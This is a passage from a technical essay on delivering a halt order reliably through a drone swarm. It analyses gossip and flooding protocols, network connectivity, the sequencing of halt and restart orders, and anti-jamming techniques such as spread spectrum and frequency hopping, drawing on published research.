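The random wait keeps neighbours from all transmitting at once. *DCP and VarDis* (Pell and Willig, 2024), a study of spreading small pieces of data through drone swarms, reports that flooding needs no map of the network, tries every path, and is fast and very reliable when the network is lightly loaded. But flooding can also cause a "broadcast storm", in which so many drones rebroadcast that their transmissions collide.

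When links are bad, each drone needs to transmit the order more than once. Suppose the only path to a drone at the head of the valley runs through three relays, and the first already has the order. If each relay transmits once at a 75% loss rate, the last drone gets the order with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%. If each relay transmits 33 times, the probability is 99.98%, provided the losses are independent.

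A drone is better off receiving the order from several neighbours than from one that repeats it more often. Three informed neighbours that each transmit 11 times give it 33 chances, the same as one neighbour transmitting 33 times, but a ridge or a local source of interference is less likely to block every transmission when they come from three directions.

### Gossip between random contacts

In a gossip protocol, each informed unit repeatedly passes the order to a few peers. The standard analysis assumes that any unit can contact any other. This assumption fits software agents on a shared network better than drones in a valley, but the analysis gives exact formulas and shows which stages of the spread take the most time.

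In push gossip, each informed unit sends the order to one randomly chosen unit in every round. With 100 units and no losses, the number of informed units roughly doubles each round at first, because a random pick almost always lands on a unit that doesn't have the order yet. Towards the end, most picks land on units that already have it. When nearly all 100 units are sending, a unit still without the order has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of not being picked in a given round, so the number of uninformed units shrinks by a factor of about e, or 2.7, per round. For n units, the doubling takes about log2 n rounds and the shrinking about ln n, or about 11 rounds in total for 100 units.

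If each message succeeds with probability q, the number of informed units at first grows by a factor of 1 + q per round, and the number of uninformed units later shrinks by a factor of e^q per round. Reaching all n units then takes log₁₊q(n) + ln(n)/q rounds. With 75% of messages lost (q = 0.25), push gossip takes about 39 rounds to reach 100 units.

In pull gossip, each uninformed unit asks a random unit whether it has the order. The start is unreliable, because there may be rounds in which nobody asks the only unit that has the order, but the order reaches the last units very quickly. If 10% of the units are still uninformed, each of them has only a 10% chance of asking another uninformed unit, so 1% remain uninformed after the next round and 0.01% after the one after that. In push-pull gossip, an informed unit passes the order to an uninformed one whichever of them made contact.

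*Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited* (Doerr and Kostrygin, 2023) derives the average time for all three protocols, with and without losses, to within a constant number of rounds.

| Protocol | Rounds without losses | 100 units | Rounds when each contact succeeds with probability q | 100 units, q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | log2 n + ln n | 11 | log(1+q) n + ln n / q | 39 |
| Pull | log2 n + log2 ln n | 9 | log(1+q) n + ln n / ln(1/(1−q)) | 37 |
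| Push-pull | log3 n + log2 ln n | 6 | log(1+2q) n + ln n / (q + ln(1/(1−q))) | 20 |

Losing three in four messages makes push gossip about three and a half times slower, but the order still spreads. *Strong Robustness of Randomized Rumor Spreading Protocols* (2010) describes this as one of the crucial advantages of random gossip: if failures are independent, losing a constant fraction of messages often only multiplies the time by a constant. Pull gossip, however, no longer finishes quickly, because even when 99 of 100 units have the order, the last one's request still fails 75% of the time.

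These are average times, but an operator needs a high probability that every unit has received the order. After 39 rounds of push gossip at q = 0.25, the expected number of uninformed units is still around one, and it falls by only 22% per round. Getting the chance that any unit remains uninformed below 1% takes roughly 18 more rounds, or about 57 in total.

The formulas apply to messages that each go to a single peer, but one radio transmission can reach every unit in range. If all 100 drones can hear one another and the loss rate is 75%, a single broadcast from the station informs about 25 of them. When those 25 each repeat the order once, a drone that still lacks it has less than a 0.1% chance of missing all 25 repeats. The drones have to take turns on the channel, but broadcasting to everyone is still far better than picking random partners when the drones are within range of one another.

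Choosing partners by priority doesn't help much either. *Priority gossip-based synchronization method for distributed data* (2026) describes simulations of 50 to 200 drones in which each drone preferred partners with a higher priority score. The drones' data converged 2.1% to 5.6% faster than with ordinary gossip, which would save about two rounds at most on a 39-round halt. Raft, a consensus algorithm that depends on a coordinator, was the slowest method in these simulations because assigning the coordinator took time.

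### Gossip that dies out too soon

The formulas above assume that informed units keep sending until every unit has the order. But no unit can tell when that has happened, so one that guesses may stop sending too early. *Simple and Optimal Randomized Fault-Tolerant Rumor Spreading* (2012) lists the lack of a simple stopping rule as a typical weakness of gossip.

Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989) calculated how many units such guesses leave without the update in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*. They first presented the work in 1987, when they were trying to keep several hundred name servers on Xerox's corporate network up to date. In one of their schemes, called rumor mongering, a unit that has the update keeps contacting random units. Each time it contacts one that already has the update, it stops sending with probability 1/k.

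Let s be the fraction of units that haven't heard and i the fraction still sending. Contacts between senders and uninformed units reduce s at the rate s × i and add to i at the same rate. Wasted contacts reduce i at the rate (1/k) × (1 − s) × i. Dividing one rate by the other removes time from the equations:

di/ds = −(k + 1)/k + 1/(ks)

If the rumour starts with a single unit in a large network, the solution is

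i = ((k + 1)/k)(1 − s) + (1/k) ln s

The gossip ends when nobody is sending any more, so i = 0. That gives the residue, the fraction of units that never hear:

s = e^(−(k+1)(1−s))

The residue is about 20% for k = 1 and about 6% for k = 2. In a swarm of 100 drones, about 20 or 6 drones, respectively, would still be flying after the others had stopped passing on the order.

Raising k can make the residue, the share of units the order never reaches, as small as the designer likes, but it increases traffic. In simulations of 1,000 sites where each site stopped after k wasted contacts, the residue fell from 18% at k = 1 to 0.12% at k = 5. If each unit sends m messages on average, a given unit misses all of them with probability of about e^(−m). The push variants that Demers and colleagues tested followed this relationship whatever their stopping rule. To bring the expected number of missed drones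 in a swarm of 100 down to 0.01, each drone has to send about nine messages. That is little traffic for a halt order, but the rumour can still die out early, and nothing then restarts it.

The same paper's remedy is anti-entropy, in which every unit regularly picks another at random, compares their stored data, and fills in whatever it is missing. Units never stop making these comparisons, so an update will eventually reach every unit with probability 1, as long as one informed unit is working and contacts keep occurring. Anti-entropy took a lot of resources at Xerox because the servers had to compare whole databases, but drones only have to compare one number, which identifies the latest halt order each has received.

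Pell and Willig tested a modern version of the same contrast in simulation. Their protocol, VarDis, uses the short beacons that drones already broadcast several times a second to avoid collisions. Each drone includes a new update in a fixed number of beacons and then stops repeating it. Drones can also keep including summaries in their beacons, which list the latest update number they hold, so that a neighbour with an older number can ask for the new data.

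The test used 17 stationary drones in a line, with a loss rate of 20% on each link and a new update every five seconds. At ten beacons a second and without summaries, the drone at the far end received only about one update in 405 when each drone sent it once. Sending each update twice raised this to about one in five, and sending it three times raised it to about five in eight. When each drone sent an update only once, doubling the beacon rate made delivery worse, probably because more beacons collided. With summaries, almost every update arrived, even when each drone sent it only once.

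At an 80% loss rate, the best version with summaries still delivered more than one in five updates across all 16 hops. Many of the missing updates were probably overwritten by the next one before they could arrive. A halt order isn't replaced every five seconds, so it could keep moving down the line until it reached the end. For a halt, continued summaries are therefore much more valuable than a few extra repeats.

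### What the messages cost

Push gossip is wasteful because most of its messages go to units that already have the order. The number of messages it needs to reach all n units with high probability grows as n ln n. *Randomized Rumor Spreading* (Karp, Schindelhauer and colleagues, 2000) presents a push-pull scheme for which the number grows only as n ln ln n, because once half of the units have the order, pull spreads it to the rest in very few rounds. For 100 units, n ln n is about 460 and n ln ln n is about 150, though these figures leave out constant factors.

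The saving in messages depends on units stopping at the right moment. If they stop too early, a constant fraction of them never hears the rumour, and if they stop too late, the extra messages cancel the saving. Karp and colleagues add a counter to the message. In each round, a unit looks at the counters of the units it is in contact with and raises its own if those with an equal or higher counter outnumber those that have a lower one or haven't heard the rumour, which suggests that the rumour has already spread widely. When its counter reaches a limit, the unit continues for a short fixed time and then stops. Karp and colleagues prove that this works even if some units fail and even if units don't choose their contacts uniformly.

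Later work weakens the case for basing a halt on this result. Doerr and Kostrygin show that if messages fail at a constant rate, push-pull needs on the order of n ln n messages, so its advantage over push shrinks to a constant factor. *Optimal epidemic dissemination* (Mercier, Hayez and Matos, 2017) shows that Karp's lower bounds on the number of messages were wrong for the model as defined, because a unit can decline to pass the rumour on. The paper's scheme, which pushes first and then pulls, needs barely more than n messages.

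However, both papers count only messages that contain the rumour, not the traffic needed to make contact. That makes sense for large database updates, but a halt order fits in a single packet even with a signature, and a request for it also takes a packet. A swarm of 100 drones that each beacon ten times a second already sends 1,000 packets a second. Adding a halt number to each packet adds little to that traffic, and the drones don't have to decide when to stop spreading the order.

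### What radio range changes

Random gossip tolerates missing links well if they are missing evenly. *Robustness of Randomized Rumour Spreading* (2019) cites a result that push gossip stays almost as fast after a fully connected network loses a vast number of links, as long as the losses are spread fairly uniformly. Limited radio range removes links very unevenly, because drones keep their links to nearby drones and lose all the others. An order therefore can't jump directly from one end of the swarm to the other.

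The number of hops therefore sets a minimum time, whatever the protocol. *Hybrid topology control* (Garg and Yu, 2026) describes the time for information to cross a robot team as depending on the network's diameter, the largest number of hops between any two robots, rather than on the number of robots. In the paper's method, a central robot chooses which links to drop so that the team can move more freely while the diameter stays below a limit. The limit restricts the robots' movement somewhat, but it gives an operator a maximum hop count to plan with.

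The number of hops an order needs also depends on where it enters the network. An order that starts at the most central unit may need only half as many as one that starts at the edge. The station at the valley's mouth is at the edge, four hops from the farthest drone. If it had a long-range link to a drone in the middle of the swarm, the order could spread in both directions from there and reach the farthest drones in about two more hops.

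Lost transmissions make each hop take longer. On a single chain with a 75% loss rate, each hop takes four transmissions on average, so four hops take 16. At ten transmissions a second, the order arrives after 1.6 seconds on average, but the operator has to wait 3.7 seconds to be 99% sure it has arrived.

All of this requires a path to exist. Suppose that n units lie at random in a region of area 1 and that each has a radio range of r. A unit has πr²n neighbours on average, and the chance that it has none is about e^(−πr²n). *Connectivity of Large Scale Networks* (2011) gives the critical range, which earlier mathematicians had proved, as

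r = √((ln n + c)/(πn))

With this range, the average number of neighbours is ln n + c, so the expected number of isolated units is n × e^(−(ln n + c)), which simplifies to e^(−c). *Connectivity and Centrality in Dense Random Geometric Graphs* (2016) uses this reasoning to explain why the probability that the whole network is connected approaches e^(−e^(−c)) as n grows.

For 100 drones, ln n is 4.6. If each drone has 4.6 neighbours on average, c is 0 and the swarm is connected only about 37% of the time. For the swarm to be connected 99% of the time, c has to be about 4.6, which means an average of 9.2 neighbours per drone. A real swarm of 100 probably needs more, because the formula is a limit for very large networks and drones at the edge have fewer neighbours.

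Near this threshold, a large network typically consists of one big group and a few isolated units. *Connectivity of Large Wireless Networks under A Generic Connection Model* (2012) proves this for links that become less likely with distance instead of failing at a fixed range, and *Connectivity of soft random geometric graphs* (Penrose, 2013) covers similar networks with random links. The typical failure is therefore an isolated unit, like Drone 57 behind its ridge.

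Reaching most of a swarm is much easier than reaching all of it. According to *Mobile Geometric Graphs, and Detection and Communication Problems in Mobile Wireless Networks* (2010), a connected group containing a constant fraction of the units appears once the average number of neighbours passes a threshold that doesn't grow with the size of the swarm. Reaching every unit requires that average to grow with ln n, where n is the number of units. So if 95 of 100 drones receive the order in a trial, that is weak evidence that a slightly stronger radio would reach the other five.

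Relaying an order from unit to unit is harder in a narrow valley than on open ground. *A curious gap in one-dimensional geometric random graphs* (2015) considers n units scattered at random along a line of length 1. A range of about ln n/(2n) is enough to leave no unit isolated, but connecting them all takes about ln n/n, twice as much, because a unit is isolated only if there are long gaps on both sides of it, whereas a single long gap anywhere cuts the line in two. For 100 drones along a 4-kilometre line, the two ranges are about 92 and 184 metres. At ranges between these, every drone may have a neighbour while the swarm is still split into groups. A check before launch that each drone can hear at least one other would miss this split, so the station has to check that it has a path to each drone.

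### Carrying the order across a gap

If the swarm splits, a drone that has the order can store it and pass it on to the next drone it meets, perhaps minutes later. Engineers call this store-and-carry delivery. *Age of Gossip With Cellular Drone Mobility* (2026) models a version of this in which a drone travels between groups that can't communicate with each other. The drone gives the latest update to units in the group it is visiting, and they spread it among themselves by push gossip.

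When a drone has to carry the order across a gap, flight time makes up most of the delay. At 10 metres per second, it takes two minutes to cross 1.2 kilometres, while the radio relays on either side take a few seconds.

Movement can make up for very poor connectivity if it mixes the swarm well. Doerr and Kostrygin analyse push gossip in a network whose links are all redrawn at random in each round. If units have one neighbour each on average, the network is never connected as a whole, and about 37% of the units have no neighbour in a given round. The order still reaches all 100 units in about 17 rounds on average, because an isolated unit will probably have a neighbour soon. Real drones don't mix this thoroughly. A survey drone that flies up and down its own strip may meet the same two neighbours all day, and it can carry an order only between them.

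A drone that obeys a halt order stops moving, so it can't carry the order to another group the way it could carry ordinary data. The operator must either let some drones keep flying as couriers, which is a problem when a helicopter is coming, or bring a transmitter to the other group. In the valley, the helicopter could broadcast the order as it approaches.

### Why a halt suits gossip, and what restarts add

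Gossip delivers messages late, repeatedly and in no particular order, which causes problems for most swarm commands. A drone that obeys "turn left 30 degrees" twice turns too far, and a flight plan fails if its parts arrive in the wrong sequence. Repetition and reordering do less harm to a halt order, because it is short enough to fit in one message and a halted drone that receives it again stays halted. If halting is final, there is also no later order to confuse it with.

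Some newer gossip protocols are selective about what they pass on. *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a swarm in which a small language model controls each drone. The drones use "interest-aware" gossip, and none is assumed to have a complete view of the swarm. A selective protocol must pass a halt order to every unit, even if it otherwise sends units only the information relevant to their current tasks.

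Restarting the swarm makes the sequence of orders matter again. Suppose the operator halts the swarm at 14:05 and restarts it at 14:30. A drone that was cut off the whole time still stores the 14:05 halt order and sends it to every drone that comes within range, which could halt the swarm again. Worse, after a second halt at 14:40, an old copy of the 14:30 restart order could make halted drones fly again.

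Demers and colleagues had the same problem with deletions. When a server deleted an entry, old copies on other servers soon brought it back. They therefore replaced the deleted entry with a "death certificate", a record that carries the time of the deletion and cancels any older copy it encounters. The servers could discard these certificates after a fixed period, such as 30 days, but any old copy that remained could then bring the entry back.

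The operator can number all halt and restart orders in a single sequence. Drones obey the order with the highest number they have seen and ignore lower ones. When a drone running VarDis receives an outdated number, it rebroadcasts the current version, which corrects the sender. A number takes so little memory that drones never need to discard it. But it must survive a reboot, or the rebooted drone will accept an old order as new. The scheme assumes that nobody can forge a high number.

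### Halting without cutting off the rest

A relay that powers down as soon as it gets the order may cut off every drone beyond it. Ordinary gossip protocols don't have this problem, because a database server keeps running after it receives an update. The best-connected drones in a swarm tend to receive the halt order first, and they are often the ones that others depend on to relay it.

The simplest remedy is to repeat the order a fixed number of times before shutting down. At ten transmissions a second, 33 repeats take 3.3 seconds, and a multirotor can brake and hover while it sends them. But repeating and then going quiet did badly in the VarDis simulations without summaries, and it fails completely if the next drone can't receive anything during those 3.3 seconds.

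A drone could instead keep relaying the order until every neighbour's beacons show that the neighbour has received it. Drones would then spend extra transmissions only where a neighbour still lacks the order. The relaying must have a time limit, though, because a crashed neighbour will never confirm, and the drone would otherwise hover until its battery ran out.

If the order names a later stopping time, as it must for close formations, every drone can relay the order until then, giving it time to cross the whole network. However, the drones nearest the helicopter keep flying as long as the farthest ones.

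The best remedy, where the hardware can cut power to the motors without cutting it to the radio, is to halt the movement but leave the radio on. A radio uses far less power than the motors, so a landed drone can keep sending the halt number for a long time, and a drone that returns from behind a ridge ten minutes later can still receive it. In hilly country, however, a drone on the ground usually has a shorter radio range than one in the air, so landing can break the link. A drone that lands in floodwater may stop relaying altogether.

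In the valley, these methods work best together. Each drone that receives the order immediately stops its survey, hovers, and adds the halt number to every beacon. It lands once its neighbours have confirmed or a set time, such as ten seconds, has passed, and it keeps beaconing from the ground. The drones that link the upper and lower valley land last.

A swarm can also repair its network when relays disappear. In *Swarm Relays*, Varadharajan, St-Onge and colleagues (2019) built chains of robots leading back to a ground station. When a relay fails, the robots on either side of it move together to close the gap. They tested the method in simulations of up to 100 robots, then on seven wheeled and six flying robots. In *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms*, Varadharajan, Adams and Beltrame (2019) gave the chains redundant links. In their simulations, the swarm kept the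 required connections and reached its targets with up to 70% of the robots in the communication backbone failing.

Redundant links help a halt order spread because it can go around a relay that has already shut down. Automatic repair is riskier. If the software mistakes a halted relay for a failed one, robots that haven't yet received the order will move towards the gap and may enter the area the operator is trying to clear. Repair should therefore begin only when a relay vanishes without having sent a halt number. A robot that has received the number from its neighbour already has the order and should be stopping too.

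## Getting the order through jamming

Repeating and relaying a halt order works well against random losses, but a jammer can keep causing losses for as long as it has power. Whether the order gets through depends first on how strong its signal is at each drone compared with the jamming.

### Received power

A radio signal weakens as it spreads out. In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the power to a quarter. Engineers express power ratios in decibels (dB), where a ratio of R is 10 × log10 R dB. A factor of 10 is therefore 10 dB, and a factor of 100 is 20 dB.

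Suppose a drone is 5 km from the station, 100 metres from another drone and 2 km from a jammer, and all of them transmit with equal power. The station's signal reaches the drone about 8 dB weaker than the jammer's (20 × log10(2/5)), or at about a sixth of its power. The other drone's signal arrives about 26 dB stronger than the jammer's (20 × log10(2,000/100)), or at about 400 times its power.

Radios differ in how much stronger than the jamming a signal must be. If this one needs a 10 dB margin, it misses the station's order but receives its peer's with 16 dB to spare, and the longest link that works is about 630 metres. Near the ground, power often falls faster than the square of the distance, which favours short links even more. If it falls with the fourth power, the station's order arrives 16 dB weaker than the jamming and the peer's arrives 52 dB stronger.

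Passing the order between close neighbours is therefore a good defence, but jamming also reduces how many neighbours each drone can reach. To cover 5 km in four hops, the drones need a range of 1.25 km. Jamming that cuts the range to 630 metres leaves each drone with about a quarter of its neighbours. A swarm of 100 randomly placed drones needs an average of about nine neighbours per drone to be reliably connected, and a drone that had nine would keep two or three. Drones that fly close together can still pass the order among themselves, but the swarm is likely to split into groups that can't reach one another.

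A jammer close to the swarm also blocks the short links. If the jammer transmits at the same power as a drone, the 100-metre link fails once the jammer is within about 320 metres of the receiving drone. At a hundred times that power, the distance grows to 3.2 km.

Jamming disrupts a transmission at the receiver, not at the sender. Interference can therefore spoil a transmission for some neighbours while others receive it correctly, as Koo, Bhandari and colleagues (2006) point out in *Reliable Broadcast in Radio Networks*. A jammer beside the ground station may drown out every reply from the drones but have little effect on the outgoing order, so an operator whose confirmations suddenly stop should keep sending it.

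### Trading speed for resistance

A halt order is tiny compared with most radio traffic. Spread spectrum uses this to resist jamming by sending the order over far more bandwidth than it needs.

In the direct-sequence version, the sender multiplies each bit, written as +1 or −1, by a fast sequence of N "chips" that are also +1 or −1. The receiver multiplies the received signal by the same sequence and adds up the results. Each chip times itself gives 1, so each bit of the order adds up to N or −N. Jamming that doesn't match the sequence gives terms of random sign, which mostly cancel and add up to only about √N. The order therefore gains a factor of √N over the jamming in amplitude, or N in power. This power advantage is called the processing gain and equals 10 × log10 N in decibels. *Jamming-resistant Broadcast Communication without Shared Keys*, by Pöpper, Strasser and Čapkun, gives a typical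 range of 20 to 60 dB, from sequences of 100 to a million chips per bit.

Using more chips per bit protects the order better against jamming but makes it slower to send. Suppose the radio sends 10 million chips a second and a halt order with its signature takes 640 bits. With 100 chips per bit, the order takes 6.4 milliseconds to send. With 10,000 it takes 0.64 seconds, which is still acceptable for a halt, but live video would be impossible at that data rate. With a million chips per bit, the order takes 64 seconds.

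The table shows how close a jammer must be to the receiving drone to break a 100-metre link, again assuming free-space propagation and a radio that needs a 10 dB margin.

| Jammer's power compared with a drone's | No spreading | 20 dB gain (6.4 ms per order) | 40 dB gain (0.64 s per order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 320 m | 32 m | 3 m |
| 100 times | 3.2 km | 320 m | 32 m |
| 10,000 times | 32 km | 3.2 km | 320 m |

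Spreading also restores the direct link from the station. The order arrived 8 dB below the jamming and had to be 10 dB above it, so it needs 18 dB of gain, which 100 chips per bit provide. Against a jammer a hundred times stronger, it needs 38 dB. An order spread enough to take 0.64 seconds to send still gets through that jamming if no ridge blocks the path. The station can therefore keep a slow, heavily spread channel only for halt orders.

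Ordinary Wi-Fi gives much less protection. *AntiJam* (Richa, Scheideler and colleagues, 2010) notes that 802.11b uses only 11 chips per bit, which is a gain of about 10 dB.

All of this assumes the jammer doesn't know the chip sequence. If it does, it can transmit the same sequence, and its signal adds up at the receiver just as the order does.

### Hopping with and without a shared secret

Frequency hopping protects the order by changing the channel many times a second, in a sequence that the sender and receivers compute from a secret key. A jammer without the key can spread its power over all the channels, which weakens it on each one, or concentrate on some of them and leave the rest unjammed.

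Suppose there are 100 channels and the jammer blocks a random 20 in each time slot. With a shared key, the sender and receiver are always on the same channel, so the order gets through with probability 0.8 per slot. In uncoordinated hopping, they have no shared key and each picks a channel at random. They pick the same one with probability 1/100, and it is free with probability 0.8, so the order gets through with probability 0.008 per slot.

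| | Shared key | Uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Success per slot | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Average wait | 1.25 slots | 125 slots |
| Slots for a 99% chance of reaching one drone | 3 | 574 |
| Success per slot after the key leaks | 0 | 0.008 |

If a slot lasts a millisecond, a drone has a 99% chance of receiving the order within 3 milliseconds with a shared key, or within 0.57 seconds with uncoordinated hopping. Reaching all 100 drones with 99% probability takes no longer with a shared key, because they all listen on the same channel and receive or miss the order together. Uncoordinated hopping needs up to about 1,150 slots, or a little over a second, which most operators could accept. It takes longer if the order doesn't fit into one slot. A drone that has to collect five different pieces, sent in random order, needs about eleven successful receptions on average, which takes 1.4 seconds.

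The last row of the table shows why uncoordinated hopping is worth the trouble. A key shared by the whole swarm exists in 100 copies, and a jammer that gets one from a compromised drone can follow the sender from channel to channel. With uncoordinated hopping, a compromised drone holds nothing that would help the jammer do this, because even legitimate receivers can't predict the sender's next channel.

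Giving each drone its own key would also limit the damage. The station would have to send the order 100 times, once on each drone's sequence, which would take 125 slots on average at 1.25 slots per drone. For a swarm of this size, that is faster than uncoordinated hopping, which takes about 650 slots on average to reach all 100 drones. Pöpper and colleagues object that individual keys scale badly. Relaying does make them awkward, because 100 drones that may all need to relay to one another would need keys for 4,950 pairs.

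Pöpper and colleagues' own scheme applies the uncoordinated idea to chip sequences. The sender picks a sequence at random from a public list, and the receivers record the signal and try the sequences until one gives a message with a valid signature. The jammer also knows the list, but it has to find the right sequence before the transmission ends, while a drone can search its recording afterwards. On the team's prototype, receiving a typical message took well under 20 seconds at 21 dB of processing gain. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 200 metres in 20 seconds. The prototype ran on general-purpose radio hardware, and the team expected a purpose-built receiver to be much faster.

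Pecina, Mohammadi and Pöpper (2017), in *Zero-Communication Seed Establishment for Anti-Jamming Techniques*, describe uncoordinated methods as having low throughput and significant delays under jamming. Low throughput hardly matters for a 640-bit order, but delay does. *Frequency hopping does not increase anti-jamming resilience of wireless channels* (2015) raises a more basic objection from information theory, which is that hopping without shared randomness can't guarantee any positive data rate unless at least one of the channels could do so alone. This is probably compatible with the 0.008, because a jammer can defeat such a link by imitating the sender, so that the receiver can't tell which message is real. Drones that hold the station's public key can discard the imitations, but the information-theoretic model includes no such key.

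If the drones don't even have a public key, the order takes much longer to get through. *Secure Communication Over Radio Channels* presents a protocol for exchanging authenticated messages with no prior secrets while an adversary interferes on t channels per round. Its running time grows as the number of communicating pairs × t² × log n, where n is the number of devices. For a station, 99 drones and 20 jammed channels, that is over a quarter of a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, or more than four minutes at a millisecond per round. Loading a public key into every drone before launch is an easy way to avoid this delay.

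Relays shorten the wait. In *Jamming-Resistant Collaborative Broadcast Using Uncoordinated Frequency Hopping*, units that already have the message also hop at random and repeat it. If 25 drones within range do this, a listener's chance of landing on a free channel with exactly one sender rises from 0.008 to about 0.16 per slot, and the average wait falls from 125 slots to about six. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021), a survey, reports that experiments confirmed that this scheme significantly improves resistance to jamming.

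These figures apply to a jammer that picks its channels blindly. A reactive jammer listens first and transmits when it detects a signal. It only needs to damage more than about 13% of the message's bits, which is the most a good error-correcting code can repair, according to Pöpper and colleagues. A jammer that takes 80% of a slot to find the right channel can therefore still ruin the order by jamming the remaining 20%. Shorter slots help against this, and so does hiding the signal below the noise with direct-sequence spreading.

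Frequency hopping with a shared key also requires synchronized clocks. A clock that runs fast by one part in a million is a full one-millisecond slot ahead after about 17 minutes. Drones that set their clocks by satellite navigation lose that correction when someone jams the signal, and must then synchronize with one another.

### Jammers with a limit on their time

The hopping calculation assumed a simple jammer, but a real one may adapt. Theorists therefore prove guarantees that hold against every strategy a jammer could follow within some limit. They usually assume the jammer knows the protocol and everything that has happened so far, but not the random choices the units are about to make.

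One line of work assumes a limit on how much of the time the jammer can block. In every sufficiently long stretch, the jammer may block any time steps it chooses, up to a fraction 1 − ε of them. If ε is 0.1, it may block up to nine steps in ten. *A Jamming-Resistant MAC Protocol for Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (Richa, Scheideler and colleagues, 2010) presents JADE, a protocol for single-channel networks that relay messages between nodes under this kind of attack.

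Each unit sends with a small probability at each step. It raises that probability slightly when it hears an idle channel and lowers it when it receives a message, so that neighbours together send about once per step. It mostly ignores steps when the channel is busy, because it can't tell jamming from a collision. Ordinary Wi-Fi treats failures as a sign of congestion and waits longer after each one, so a jammer can nearly silence it by blocking the channel a small part of the time.

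JADE's messages succeed in at least a constant fraction of the unjammed steps. This guarantee requires either that the network is connected and the jamming is the same everywhere, or that every drone has at least 2/ε others in range, where ε is the minimum fraction of time the jammer leaves each drone free. If ε is 0.1, each drone needs 20 neighbours. This is roughly because a jammer that can treat each drone differently could otherwise let a drone hear only when its neighbours can't. Twenty drones that are each free 10% of the time have free time adding up to 200%, so some of their free steps must overlap. Under such jamming, drones with only nine neighbours each have the guarantee only if every one of them is free at least 22% of the time.

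AntiJam, the same team's protocol for units that are all in range of one another, also withstands reactive jammers, which check whether the channel is busy before deciding whether to jam. The proven fraction of useful steps is constant for a given ε, but it shrinks as e^(−c/ε²) for some constant c. If c were 1 and the jammer blocked 90% of the time (ε = 0.1), the fraction would be e^(−100), which is too small to be useful to an operator. In simulations, however, AntiJam kept up a steady throughput in conditions where the standard Wi-Fi protocol delivered almost nothing.

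These theorems also do not guarantee that the whole swarm halts. They concern the total number of successful receptions across the network, which can be high even if one drone receives nothing.

### Jammers with a limited budget

A battery-powered jammer can transmit only a limited number of times. If the drones know the limit, the simplest defence is to send the order more times than the jammer can block it. Koo and colleagues consider up to t faulty units in any neighbourhood, each able to cause at most c collisions. A unit that sends its message t × c + 1 times is certain to reach its neighbours, because the faulty units can spoil at most t × c copies. Jamming therefore slows the broadcast but can't prevent it. With three compromised drones able to cause 50 collisions each, a unit would have to send the message 151 times.

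The drones usually won't know the adversary's transmission limit, and a clever adversary can delay them by more than one round per transmission. *Of malicious motes and suspicious sensors* (Gilbert, Guerraoui and Newport, 2008) studies two honest units and an adversary that can jam or forge up to β messages, where the units don't know β. The adversary can delay communication by 2β rounds, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible messages. The ratio of delay to transmissions, called the "jamming gain", is therefore about two. At that ratio, a jammer with enough battery for an hour of continuous transmission could delay the exchange for about two hours.

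More channels and more swarm units help a message get through jamming. *Broadcasting Competitively against Adaptive Adversary in Multi-channel Radio Networks* (Chen and Zheng, 2020) assumes that sending, listening or jamming on one channel for one slot uses one unit of energy, and that the jammer has T units of energy in total. If the swarm units are all in range of one another and T is large, every one of them has the message after a time proportional to T/C, where C is the number of channels. No protocol can do fundamentally better, because the jammer can block all C channels for T/C slots. For example, a jammer with a million units of energy can block 100 channels for 10,000 slots, which is ten seconds if each slot lasts a millisecond.

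Each device uses only about √(T/n) energy, ignoring logarithmic factors, because it transmits and listens rarely and at random. Suppose a sender transmits in 100 random slots out of 10,000 on one channel, and a receiver listens in 100 random slots. The probability that they coincide at least once is about 63%. A jammer that doesn't know which slots they will use can block half of all the slots, using 5,000 units of energy, and the probability is still about 39%. The drones' radios can therefore outlast a jammer with a much larger battery, which is useful if the drones have landed and are waiting with little power left. A drone that is still flying will probably exhaust its motor battery long before its radio's energy use matters.

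The order also has to cross several hops, and the jammer can attack each of them. *Securing Every Bit* (Alistarh, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) considers a network in which compromised units may jam, lie or impersonate others, with at most β hostile transmissions in any neighbourhood, and in which honest units use no cryptography. The protocol relies on the fact that compromised units can't make a transmission look like silence, although they can fill a silent round with noise.

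The sender transmits for a 1 and stays silent for a 0, and handles two bits in six rounds:

1. The sender sends the first bit.
2. Receivers that heard anything echo it.
3. The sender sends the second bit.
4. Receivers echo again.
5. The sender transmits a veto if an echo differs from what it sent.
6. Receivers that heard a veto transmit one too, so that the sender knows the attempt failed.

If a jammer turns a 0 into a 1, the receivers echo the 1. The sender notices the unexpected echo and vetoes, and everyone tries again. The jammer can't hide the veto. It can force repeats, but it must transmit at least once for each one.

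A broadcast over D hops takes time proportional to β × D plus the message length in bits. Units pass on each bit before the next one arrives, so the delay at each hop isn't multiplied by the message length. For a 16-bit message over four hops, with β at 100 hostile transmissions per neighbourhood, this gives 416, whereas sending the full message hop by hop could give 6,400. Both figures leave out constant factors. In simulations with 800 devices, a tenth of them jamming, the delay grew in proportion to the jammers' budget. The faster version of the protocol took about seven times as long as plain flooding, which has no defence against malicious interference.

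Drones that can check a signature don't need all this to recognize a genuine order. Signing the order and flooding the network with it is much simpler, as Alistarh and colleagues acknowledge. But signatures don't reduce the β × D term, because a jammer that can't forge an order can still block it at every hop.

### When the jammer has no limit

Each of these guarantees assumes a limit on the jammer's power, channels, time or transmissions. If a jammer blocks every channel at a drone in every round, no protocol can deliver anything to that drone, and it is as cut off as drone 57 behind its ridge.

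Alistarh and colleagues argue that continuous jamming is hard to sustain because it drains the attacker's batteries and makes the attacker easier to find. This is persuasive if the jammer is a compromised drone in the swarm, but much less so if it is a vehicle with a generator. The operator can still have a deadline that starts when the jamming ends. To meet that deadline, the station and every drone that holds the order must keep sending it during the jamming, because nobody can know in advance when the channel will clear.

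A drone that hovers in a jammed area can't receive orders, so it may regain contact sooner by moving. If it flies directly away from the jammer at 10 metres per second, it leaves a 320-metre blackout zone in about half a minute. But this means flying further when the operator may already have ordered it to stop.

### Second channels

An order sent by two routes fails only if both routes fail. If radio and light each independently fail to reach a drone 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time. A second radio in the same band helps little against a jammer, since one transmitter may block both. Even two different kinds of receiver are useless if they connect to the same flight computer and it crashes.

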